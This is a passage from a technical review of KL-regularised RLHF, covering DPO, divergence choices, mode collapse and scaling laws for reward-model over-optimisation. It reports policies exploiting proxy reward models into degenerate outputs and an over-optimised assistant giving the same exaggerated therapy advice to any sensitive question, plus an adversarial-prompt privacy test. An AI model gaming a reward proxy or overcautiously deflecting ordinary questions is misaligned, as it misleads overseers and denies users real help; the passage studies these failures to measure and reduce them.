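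Korbak also values the prior as a safety constraint, because nobody can be sure of having the right reward function and human text contains a lot of information about what people want. Staying close to the prior may keep a model's reasoning understandable to people. But human text also contains falsehoods and prejudices, so the prior needs correcting.

The prior and the likelihood do not determine when an agent should explore. An agent that is unsure of its rewards should sometimes act to learn more about them. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, a 2020 conference paper, shows that the popular "RL as inference" approximation can perform poorly even on very basic problems of this kind.

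### How well the posterior describes a real run

The proof equates RLHF with conditioning only at the optimum. Korbak distinguishes this result from the stronger "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" of Hubinger and colleagues, which holds that the policies developers train in practice are best seen as conditional versions of the original model.

A training run can nearly maximise its objective and still end far from the posterior. As the proof of the optimum showed, a policy's objective falls short of the maximum by β·KL(π‖π*). With β = 0.02, a shortfall of 0.1 units of reward corresponds to a divergence of 5 nats. A policy could stop producing responses that hold 99% of the posterior's probability, keep the relative probabilities of the rest, and lose only 0.09 units. A small β makes the target more concentrated and weakens the incentive to match it.

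Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022. Tilted policies have this property if rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The mean reward then rises by s²/β at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s·√(2·KL). But almost any smooth path shows the same pattern near the reference, because reward grows linearly with the distance moved while divergence grows quadratically. The pattern is therefore only weak evidence that real runs pass through posteriors.

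### Direct preference optimization

The formula for the optimum gives a policy for every reward, and it also works in reverse. Rafailov and colleagues used this to train directly on preference data in 2023, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Their method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). As in the proof of the optimum, the reward equals β·log(π*/π_ref) plus β·log Z(x). Every policy π is therefore the optimum for a reward of this form, and the term with Z(x) cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt. If y_w is the response that the labeller preferred and y_l the one they rejected, the difference is

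m = β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

and the model's probability for the labeller's choice is σ(m). Making the recorded choices as probable as possible means minimising

L = −E[log σ(m)]

This is the DPO loss. In the toy example with β = 1, the policy (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) has log-ratios of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These log-ratios are the original rewards minus log Z, so they predict the same choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild assumptions, any reward equals β·log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt.

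The gradient raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with weight β·σ(−m). At the start the policy equals the reference, so m is 0 and σ(−m) is 0.5 for every pair. σ(−m) falls to 0.05 when m reaches 3, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly or ranks correctly by only a small margin. Without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO-based RLHF and produced summaries and single-turn dialogue of equal or better quality.

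DPO and RLHF share an optimum only if the comparisons determine the reward of every response. Real datasets cover few responses, and the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. The probability of the preferred response can therefore fall during training, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. If a pair has only one label, the loss keeps decreasing as this difference grows, whatever the value of β, so no finite difference is optimal for that pair. DPO also never measures the KL divergence on the policy's own samples, and it too is prone to over-optimisation.

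The dataset may also come from a different model than the one being trained. When the original supervised model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference model on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch.

### Matching the target with other divergences

Once a developer has specified a target distribution p, they can choose how to train the policy π to approximate it. Khalifa and colleagues introduced generative distributional control (GDC) in 2021, which defines p explicitly and minimises the forward KL, KL(p‖π). RLHF minimises the reverse KL, KL(π‖p), where p is the reference policy tilted by the reward.

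For a yes-or-no requirement, GDC uses the target π_ref·b from the swearing example. Of all distributions that meet the requirement, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference.

GDC can also control proportions. Suppose 20% of the biographies that the reference model writes are about women and the developer wants 50%. Multiplying the probability of every biography of a woman by 4 and renormalising achieves this. The result is a tilted reference with a reward of log 4 for those biographies, at β = 1. RLHF could aim for the same distribution, but someone would first have to work out that reward from the reference's proportions, because the goal can't be expressed as a score for a single biography alone.

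Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, extended the approach to a whole family of divergences. Each one comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D_f(π‖p) = E_p[f(π/p)]

The gradient has the same form as REINFORCE, with −f′(π/p) in place of the reward. For the reverse KL, this pseudo-reward equals log(p/π) up to an additive constant, as does the penalised RLHF reward divided by β. The pseudo-rewards below omit the constant and are for a text that is 100 times as likely under the target as under the policy, and for one that is 100 times less likely.

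| Divergence | p/π = 100 | p/π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 100 | 0.01 |
| Reverse KL | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 3.9 | −0.7 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Under the forward KL, a single rare text can dominate a batch. The reverse KL avoids this, but its pseudo-reward falls without limit as the target probability approaches zero, which is a problem when the target gives some texts zero probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, has neither problem.

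All these divergences have the same minimum, the target itself, so the choice between them matters only if the network cannot represent the target or training stops early. Go and colleagues compared the four on 13 tasks, including sentiment, gender balance, factual summaries and code that compiles, and found that the choice matters a good deal in practice. No divergence was best everywhere, and they traded off alignment with the target against diversity in different ways. Jensen–Shannon often gave a good balance and frequently beat the forward KL by a wide margin, in some cases even when success was measured by the forward KL. The differences persisted across models from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters. These results support separating the choice of target from the method of reaching it.

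Conditioning can begin earlier, during pretraining. Korbak reports experiments where a scorer labelled passages of the training text as good or bad, and the model learned to predict text given its label. Conditioning the model on the "good" label then approximates a posterior without reward maximisation. One test used adversarial prompts to try to make models reveal personal information. After ten rounds of attack, the model trained with labels from the start behaved about as badly as a model given labels only during fine-tuning did after one round.

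### Sampling from the posterior without training

One can also sample from the posterior directly. Drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping each with probability equal to its probability of success gives exact samples, but it discards most responses when good ones are rare. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this waste by evaluating responses before they are finished. It generates several in parallel, periodically dropping the unpromising ones and copying the promising ones.

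*Agentic Monte Carlo* applies this to agents built on commercial models, whose parameters outsiders cannot train. The commercial model serves as the prior. A smaller network learns to predict future reward from the agent's past attempts, and its estimate V of the state s reached at step t sets the weight of each attempt:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ · exp(V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) + r(sₜ₋₁)/β)

An attempt gains weight when its estimated value rises. If V were the exact soft value, the weighted attempts would converge to the posterior as their number grew.

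The scores below are for two OpenAI models on three simulated tasks: online shopping, science experiments and crafting items in a game. For both "best of 15" and the new method, the score is the highest of 15 attempts.

| Task | Model | One attempt | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Shopping | GPT-5.1 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
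| Science | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Science | GPT-5.1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Crafting | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Crafting | GPT-5.1 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt comes from making 15 attempts. The guidance usually adds something, but it hurt GPT-5.1's performance on the crafting task. According to the team, GPT-5.1 was already good at this task, so its attempts were too similar to teach the value network much, and the method then dropped some attempts that would have succeeded.

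The team also compared the method with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on the science task. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each response against others for the same prompt. With the same three-billion-parameter model, sampling needed 25 attempts per task to beat GRPO training.

These experiments show that the posterior view can lead to useful algorithms, but they do not test whether the samples follow the posterior. Picking the best of 15 attempts favours high reward more than posterior sampling would, and the value network learns the ordinary average of future reward instead of the soft value. The method also requires running many attempts and discarding all but one, which is harder in a real shop than in a simulated one.

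### Whether the penalty preserves diversity

Korbak and colleagues write that the penalty maintains the original model's fluency and diversity, and Rafailov and colleagues write that it prevents collapse to single high-reward answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that it prevents collapse. If the reference gives every response some probability, so does the tilted reference, because exp(r/β) is never zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula.

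The proof is correct, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. In the toy example with β = 0.1, C has a probability of 0.9999, and B would appear less than once in 10,000 samples. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, if two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

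Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference at the optimum, whatever the value of β. Many training runs for mathematics give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0, so this applies to all correct answers. If the reference gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability. That is a demanding standard, given that the optimum is as varied among correct answers as the reference was.

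When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one the policy favours. In one simulation, the reference log-probability of a response with reward 1.0 was 1.9 nats lower than that of a response with reward 0.75. The formula predicts that the two are equally probable at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the lower-reward response at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward response at β = 0.10.

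### Mode-seeking and the direction of the KL

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the reverse KL is called mode-seeking, and the forward KL mass-covering, because of how they behave when the fitted distribution is too simple for its target. When a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two peaks, the reverse KL makes it settle on one peak, while the forward KL stretches it over both. A distribution flexible enough to match the target will cover both peaks under either divergence. Language models are very flexible, so at the optimum the shape of the target matters more than the direction of the KL. This differs from the many accounts that blame lost diversity on the reverse KL and recommend the forward KL. The labels may still describe a run that stops short of the optimum.

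Replacing the RLHF penalty with a forward KL, β·KL(π_ref‖π), changes the target itself. The optimum becomes

π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the toy example with β = 0.1, this gives (0.02, 0.03, 0.95), so A and B remain far more likely than under the usual penalty with the same β. But correct answers with equal rewards still keep their proportions from the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with this penalty does not, in general, minimise a forward KL to any fixed target, so the mass-covering label does not carry over.

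### Experiments on collapse

GX-Chen and colleagues asked a three-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random. They trained it with penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03, rewarding both answers equally if the format was correct. All but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the original model already preferred.

This result does not follow from the optimum, which keeps the original proportions of the two answers. The training process is a more likely cause. Dropping an answer that holds half the probability raises the KL penalty by β·log 2, which is 0.02 at β = 0.03, compared with a reward of 1. Ordinary gradient ascent, which multiplies each advantage by the answer's probability, also favours whichever correct answer is already more common. Suppose a tabular softmax policy gives the answer "1" with probability 0.4, the answer "2"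 with probability 0.2, and a badly formatted answer otherwise. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4, but a gradient step of size 1 raises their logits by 0.16 and 0.08 respectively. A natural-gradient step would preserve the ratio of their probabilities.

To get a more varied target, GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward. Their method, MARA, picks an anchor response z from those that score above a threshold, usually the one most likely under the reference. Every other response y above the threshold then receives the reward

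r(z) + β·(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The bonus for unlikely responses exactly offsets their lower probability under the reference policy, so all responses above the threshold are equally probable at the optimum. In the toy example with β = 1 and a threshold of 1, the target distribution is (0.23, 0.38, 0.38). On the task with two answers, many MARA runs gave 1 and 2 about equally often.

The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on creative requests and compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that uses the other samples' rewards as a baseline.

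| Method | Training reward | Reward from a second model | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.8 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.6 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.4 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.3 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

With standard errors of about 0.25, ordinary training did not measurably reduce the number of distinct answers, and only MARA with the forward KL clearly raised it. Semantic diversity fell under every method. In a drug-discovery task, MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm, but their structures were not clearly more varied.

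*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the reward term and argues that the KL penalty only opposes this effect. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability under the policy. If the gradient calculation treats this ratio as constant, each step increases Σ r(y)·log π(y), which is largest when probabilities are proportional to rewards. In the toy example, B would have probability 1/3 and C 2/3. This amounts to minimising a forward KL to a target that does not depend on the reference policy, and a KL penalty can then pull the policy back towards the original model.

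These remedies assume that a high reward indicates a good response. With MARA at β = 0.01, a response that is 100 nats less likely than the anchor under the reference policy gets a bonus of 1. If the response scored above the threshold only because the reward model overrated it, the bonus cancels the penalty that should have discouraged it.

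## Over-optimisation measured against KL divergence, 2022 to 2026

Several teams have measured how far a policy can move from its reference before higher reward-model scores no longer correspond to better responses. They usually plot quality against KL(π‖π_ref), so their results also show how well the KL penalty protects against over-optimisation.

### Evidence from human judgements

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes an experiment in which labellers compared human-written summaries with those of several policies, each trained against the same reward model with a different KL penalty coefficient. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

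One policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model, or more than 5 nats per token on average, since the task limited summaries to 48 tokens. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a plea for help. Its other summaries used many of the same odd phrases, though they still gave the rough gist of each post.

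The team's other policies stayed much closer to the reference policy. Three runs with the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and reward model ended at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 respectively. Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the divergence fivefold. This is close to the fourfold increase expected for the tilted reference if rewards are normally distributed, because its divergence is then proportional to 1/β².

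Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested for over-optimisation in chat assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, then used one to train the assistant and the other to check the result. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. This check can miss errors that both reward models share, but crowdworkers' ratings also rose less than the scores predicted.

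An earlier set of policies showed such a failure, answering any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as seeking therapy. Bai and colleagues concluded that these policies had been over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness.

In Bai and colleagues' experiments, reward rose in proportion to √KL for much of training, as it should for small changes to a policy. The KL penalty had little effect. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so it subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. A difference of 0.1 changes the predicted chance that a labeller prefers a response from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues wrote that the penalty might be unnecessary. They also guessed that the linear relationship between reward and √KL might be an upper limit on the reward available at a given KL, which is correct when rewards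 are normally distributed.

### A synthetic gold reward

Measuring the whole curve with human labels would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score. The gold model is itself an imperfect stand-in for people, and the experiment does not measure its errors.

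The team optimised the policy in two ways. One was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest proxy score. This needs no training, but it still defines a policy, whose divergence from the reference is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

To derive this, let u be the share of the reference's probability that lies on responses with lower scores than a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws falls below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the log of this density, taken under the same density, which is log n + (n−1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

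For best-of-n sampling with n = 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is 5.9 nats. The divergence depends on the order of the scores, not their size. The formula assumes that no two draws tie, and the true divergence is lower if the same response can be drawn twice. In the toy example, where A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, best-of-2 returns them with probabilities 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36. The true divergence from the reference is then 0.14 nats, while the formula gives 0.19.

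### The fitted laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues shifted the gold scores so that the initial policy had an average of zero. Writing d for √KL, they found that these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

- Best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is where log d = a/b − 1.

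| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot hold near the start of training. However, the alternatives the team tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

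Larger proxies gave later and higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every proxy, while b fell smoothly as proxy size increased. The peak distance depends exponentially on a/b, so a modest fall in b increases it substantially. If a/b rises from 3 to 3.5, the KL at the peak increases 2.7 times.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons substantially improved the result, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.

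The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and scores on a single prompt are more erratic. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a pothole as the answer, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

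Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain why the average gold score falls. Choosing responses with high proxy scores partly selects for noise that raises the score, which slows the rise in gold score but does not reverse it. If the noise has the same variance as the gold score, each extra unit of proxy score still adds half a unit of gold score on average. A decline requires heavier-tailed errors or some other fault in the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy's shift away from the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

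### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in a set of runs where the policy and the proxy had 1.2 billion parameters each. The coefficient did not change the gold score at any given KL from the initial policy. A larger coefficient only made the run settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping an unpenalised run early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them, so the team set the penalty to zero in all other experiments.

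The idealised updates from the analysis of InstructGPT's two anchors predict this equivalence. They pass through the same family of tilted policies with or without the penalty toward the reference, but only the penalised run stops. Both runs should therefore have the same policy at a given KL, and so the same gold and proxy scores. The proxy scores differed in the PPO runs, so real training follows this path only roughly.

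The penalty is still useful despite the equivalence. A penalised run can settle by itself, whereas a developer using early stopping must measure true quality during training or know in advance where it peaks. With either method, the developer has to choose a good stopping point.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They mostly used default PPO settings and tested the penalty with one pair of model sizes. PPO's clipping also restrained their unpenalised runs by discouraging large changes from π_old, which slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. Without a KL penalty, the divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew at a roughly steady rate. Clipping delays the peak but does not stop the policy from passing it. Gao and colleagues could not explain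 why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

The poor human ratings that InstructGPT received with β = 0 may be consistent with these results, because the two studies compared policies differently. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL, while *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, compared coefficients. Its standard run had a fixed length, and at a fixed length the coefficient largely determines how far the policy moves. A run with β = 0 can go well past the peak, and a run with β = 2 can stop far short of it. Both then get poor ratings, even if the unpenalised run produced a good policy earlier. The paper does not report ratings for those earlier policies, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

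Instability is another possible reason, because a run that breaks down may have no stopping point as good as the peak of a stable run. *SuperHF* (2023) reports a sweep in which the average test reward was −2.86 with no penalty, −1.85 with a coefficient of 0.2, and −2.13 with 0.4. It attributes the low scores at small coefficients to unstable training. However, the team had tuned the other settings for its best penalised run and kept them fixed, which may have disadvantaged the unpenalised run.

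### Why KL does not compare methods

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, and also more to reach its peak gold score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had already reported that labellers found the two methods' summaries about equally good at equal average reward, although PPO's policy was further from the supervised model. The paper's final PPO policies were 14 and 18 nats from the supervised model, compared with 5.2 nats for best-of-512.

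One reason is that a policy can change in ways that do not affect reward. For example, it might switch to equally good synonyms. If this adds 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response adds 10 nats of KL. Best-of-n avoids this extra KL because responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities from the reference. PPO changes parameters that affect many responses at once, and each update starts from the previous policy, so such changes can build up.

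A policy can also change in an important way while its divergence from the reference stays small. Raising the probability of one harmful response from 0.1% to 10%, while scaling down all the others by the same factor, gives a KL divergence of only 0.37 nats. KL is a useful measure of progress within one method and setup, but a value of 10 nats does not represent the same amount of optimisation for PPO as for best-of-n.

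Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score than when they plotted it against KL. Reinforcement learning still had a wider gap between the two scores at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score. A KL limit that works for one method should therefore be tested again before it is used for the other.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

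DPO learns directly from comparisons, so there is no separate reward model to exploit, but its models over-optimise too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, compared DPO with two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. All three use DPO's margin m between the preferred and the rejected response, but they apply different losses to it:

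| Method | Loss | Effect of a large margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | Loss keeps falling, ever more slowly |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | Loss rises once m exceeds 1 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | Loss stays at zero once m exceeds 1 |

The team trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a weak KL constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so in those cases over-optimisation began well before the models had seen any comparison twice.

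At a given β, IPO reached lower KL than the other two methods and was less prone to over-optimisation, as expected from its loss. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference, and its performance declined almost immediately under all three methods.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the form of their best-of-n law, did about as well. The result therefore supports a rise and fall in win rate as √KL grows more than it supports the formula's logarithmic term. The win rates also came from GPT-4's judgements rather than human ones.

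Choosing when to stop training was difficult because the usual training statistics predicted summary quality poorly. A model's accuracy at predicting which response people preferred had almost no correlation with the quality of its own summaries for DPO and SLiC. The correlation was weak for IPO, and existed only because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss was no better a predictor than accuracy.

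Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the many policies that fit a limited set of comparisons equally well. Suppose there are three possible responses. One labeller prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody judges the third. If the reference policy gives all three equal probability, any policy that gives the first two equal probability minimises DPO's loss. The policies (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) both do so, but their KL divergences from the reference are 0.32 and 0.99 nats, so RLHF's KL penalty would be larger for the second.

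A small experiment confirmed that this can happen during training. The team trained a simple recurrent network on a single comparison between two sequences. The probabilities of both sequences fell, and sequences absent from the data gained substantial probability.

### An upper limit on the gain at a given KL

More comparison data can also delay over-optimisation, especially if it covers the current policy's responses. Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons from their latest policies about once a week, then trained new reward models and policies. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the policy whose data included these newer comparisons.

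Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of repeating this process. If a and b stay the same and distances add up, k rounds that each cover d/k give

k·(d/k)·(a − b·log(d/k)) = d·(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The extra gold score is b·d·log k, and it comes from training a new proxy in each round, not from resetting the reference while keeping the old reward. The assumptions behind this formula were not tested, and the formula must fail when the steps become very small.

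Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much reward a given number of comparisons can support. Part of their answer is a limit on the gain at a KL of at most K, even for a policy with perfect information about the reward. To derive this limit for one prompt, start from the identity that proved the tilted reference optimal. For any β above zero and any policy π, it implies that

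E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ β·log Z, where Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)]

Suppose that rewards under the reference are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then log Z = μ/β + σ²/(2β²). Any policy with a KL of at most K therefore satisfies

E_π[r] − μ ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

In this proof β is only a free number, so one can choose the value that makes the right-hand side smallest. That value is σ/√(2K), and it gives

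E_π[r] − μ ≤ σ√(2K)

The tilted reference has exactly this gain, as shown earlier, so it reaches the limit. Bai and colleagues suspected that a linear function of √KL might be an upper limit, and this result shows they were right for normally distributed rewards.

Best-of-16 sampling comes close to the limit when it selects on the true reward. Its KL is 1.84 nats, so the limit is 1.92σ. The highest of 16 normal draws averages 1.77σ, or 92% of that limit.

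Optimising a policy on a proxy reward raises the true reward less than optimising on the true reward itself, for the same KL divergence from the reference policy. If the two rewards are jointly normal under the reference policy with correlation ρ, tilting that policy by the proxy raises the mean true reward by ρσ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and K is the KL divergence. With a correlation of 0.5, the policy needs four times the KL divergence to make the same gain as it would with the true reward.

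### What the comparisons can support

Aouad and colleagues combined this limit with one that depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward and suits a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy chooses responses without regard to reward.

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. A policy can therefore gain no more than it would by always finding the best suitable response among those in the data. On average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. Let G be the largest gain among them, or zero if none is above average. For any t above zero,

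E[G] ≤ (1/t)·log E[exp(tG)] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second replaces the exponential of the maximum by one plus the sum of the exponentials of all the candidates' gains. Choosing the best t gives σ√(2·log(1+2pM)). A policy must respect both limits, so

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1+2pM)})

The team also proved that a suitable set of comparisons comes within a constant factor of this limit. The set includes every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. The best achievable gain therefore grows like √min(log M, K). The same form holds when labellers sometimes choose the worse response, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

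This law implies steeply diminishing returns from data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40%. If the KL budget K is well below log(pM), the policy misses some of the available reward. If K is well above it, the extra divergence cannot raise the best achievable gain and may expose errors in the proxy. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that K grow in line with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats.

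A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The team trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. They repeated the test with tilting, which reweights the same responses by the exponential of the proxy reward.

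With the smallest proxy and best-of-n, √log M, where M is the amount of data, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When random errors changed about a third of the labels, √log M still explained about 95%, but log M did slightly better. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured √log M over log M for the two larger proxies but could not distinguish between them for the smallest. The results clearly support peak reward growing very slowly with the amount of data, but only weakly favour √log M over log M.

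The experiments test the height of the peak better than they test the rule for K. The team found each peak from gold rewards, which a developer with only a proxy does not have. The quantity p is also a simplification that nobody has measured for a real dataset. A developer can therefore use the rule to decide how much to raise an existing budget when more data arrive, but not to set the first budget.

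The theory explains why gains level off but doesn't explain why they reverse. In the team's construction, the proxy equals the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy that maximises the proxy never loses gold reward on average by moving further from the reference policy. Real proxies have systematic errors, and in the experiments the gold scores for individual prompts were skewed rather than normally distributed.

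The team trained no policies and used no human labels. A KL budget calibrated with best-of-n or tilting could also stop a PPO run long before it reaches its best policy, because some of PPO's divergence comes from changes that do not affect reward.

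## What the penalty guarantees and where it fails, 2024 to 2026

The over-optimisation experiments suggest that the KL penalty works mainly by stopping a run early. A clearer advantage, shown in proofs published since 2024, is that a learner needs less data to come close to the best penalised policy. Other proofs and experiments show that a small KL divergence gives little protection against some errors in the reward or the reference policy.

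### Less data to reach the penalised optimum

A developer who always picks the response with the highest estimated reward needs about 1/ε² noisy ratings to tell apart two responses whose true rewards differ by ε, because the noise in an average of n ratings falls as 1/√n. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that, when ε is small, about 1/(βε) ratings are enough to come within ε of the maximum of the KL-penalised objective. They also prove that some problems require this many ratings, whatever the method.

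The improvement comes from the curvature of the penalised objective. As the proof of the optimum showed, a policy falls short of the maximum by β·KL(π‖π*). *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the same identity for tasks with many steps, where the divergences add up over the states that the policy visits. Now let Δ(y) be the error in the estimated reward of response y. Training on the estimate leads to the policy π*·exp(Δ/β), normalised, and for small errors its shortfall is

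β·KL(π‖π*) ≈ Var(Δ)/(2β)

where the variance is over responses from π*. The shortfall depends on the square of the error, which falls as 1/n. In the toy example with β = 1, underestimating the reward of C, the best response, by 0.2 costs 0.0050, and underestimating it by 0.1 costs only 0.0012. Without a penalty, a small error can switch the policy from one response to another. With the penalty, it only shifts some probability between them.

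The faster rate applies when ε is smaller than β. With β = 0.02 and ε = 0.001, for example, 1/(βε) is 50,000 and 1/ε² is a million, ignoring shared factors.

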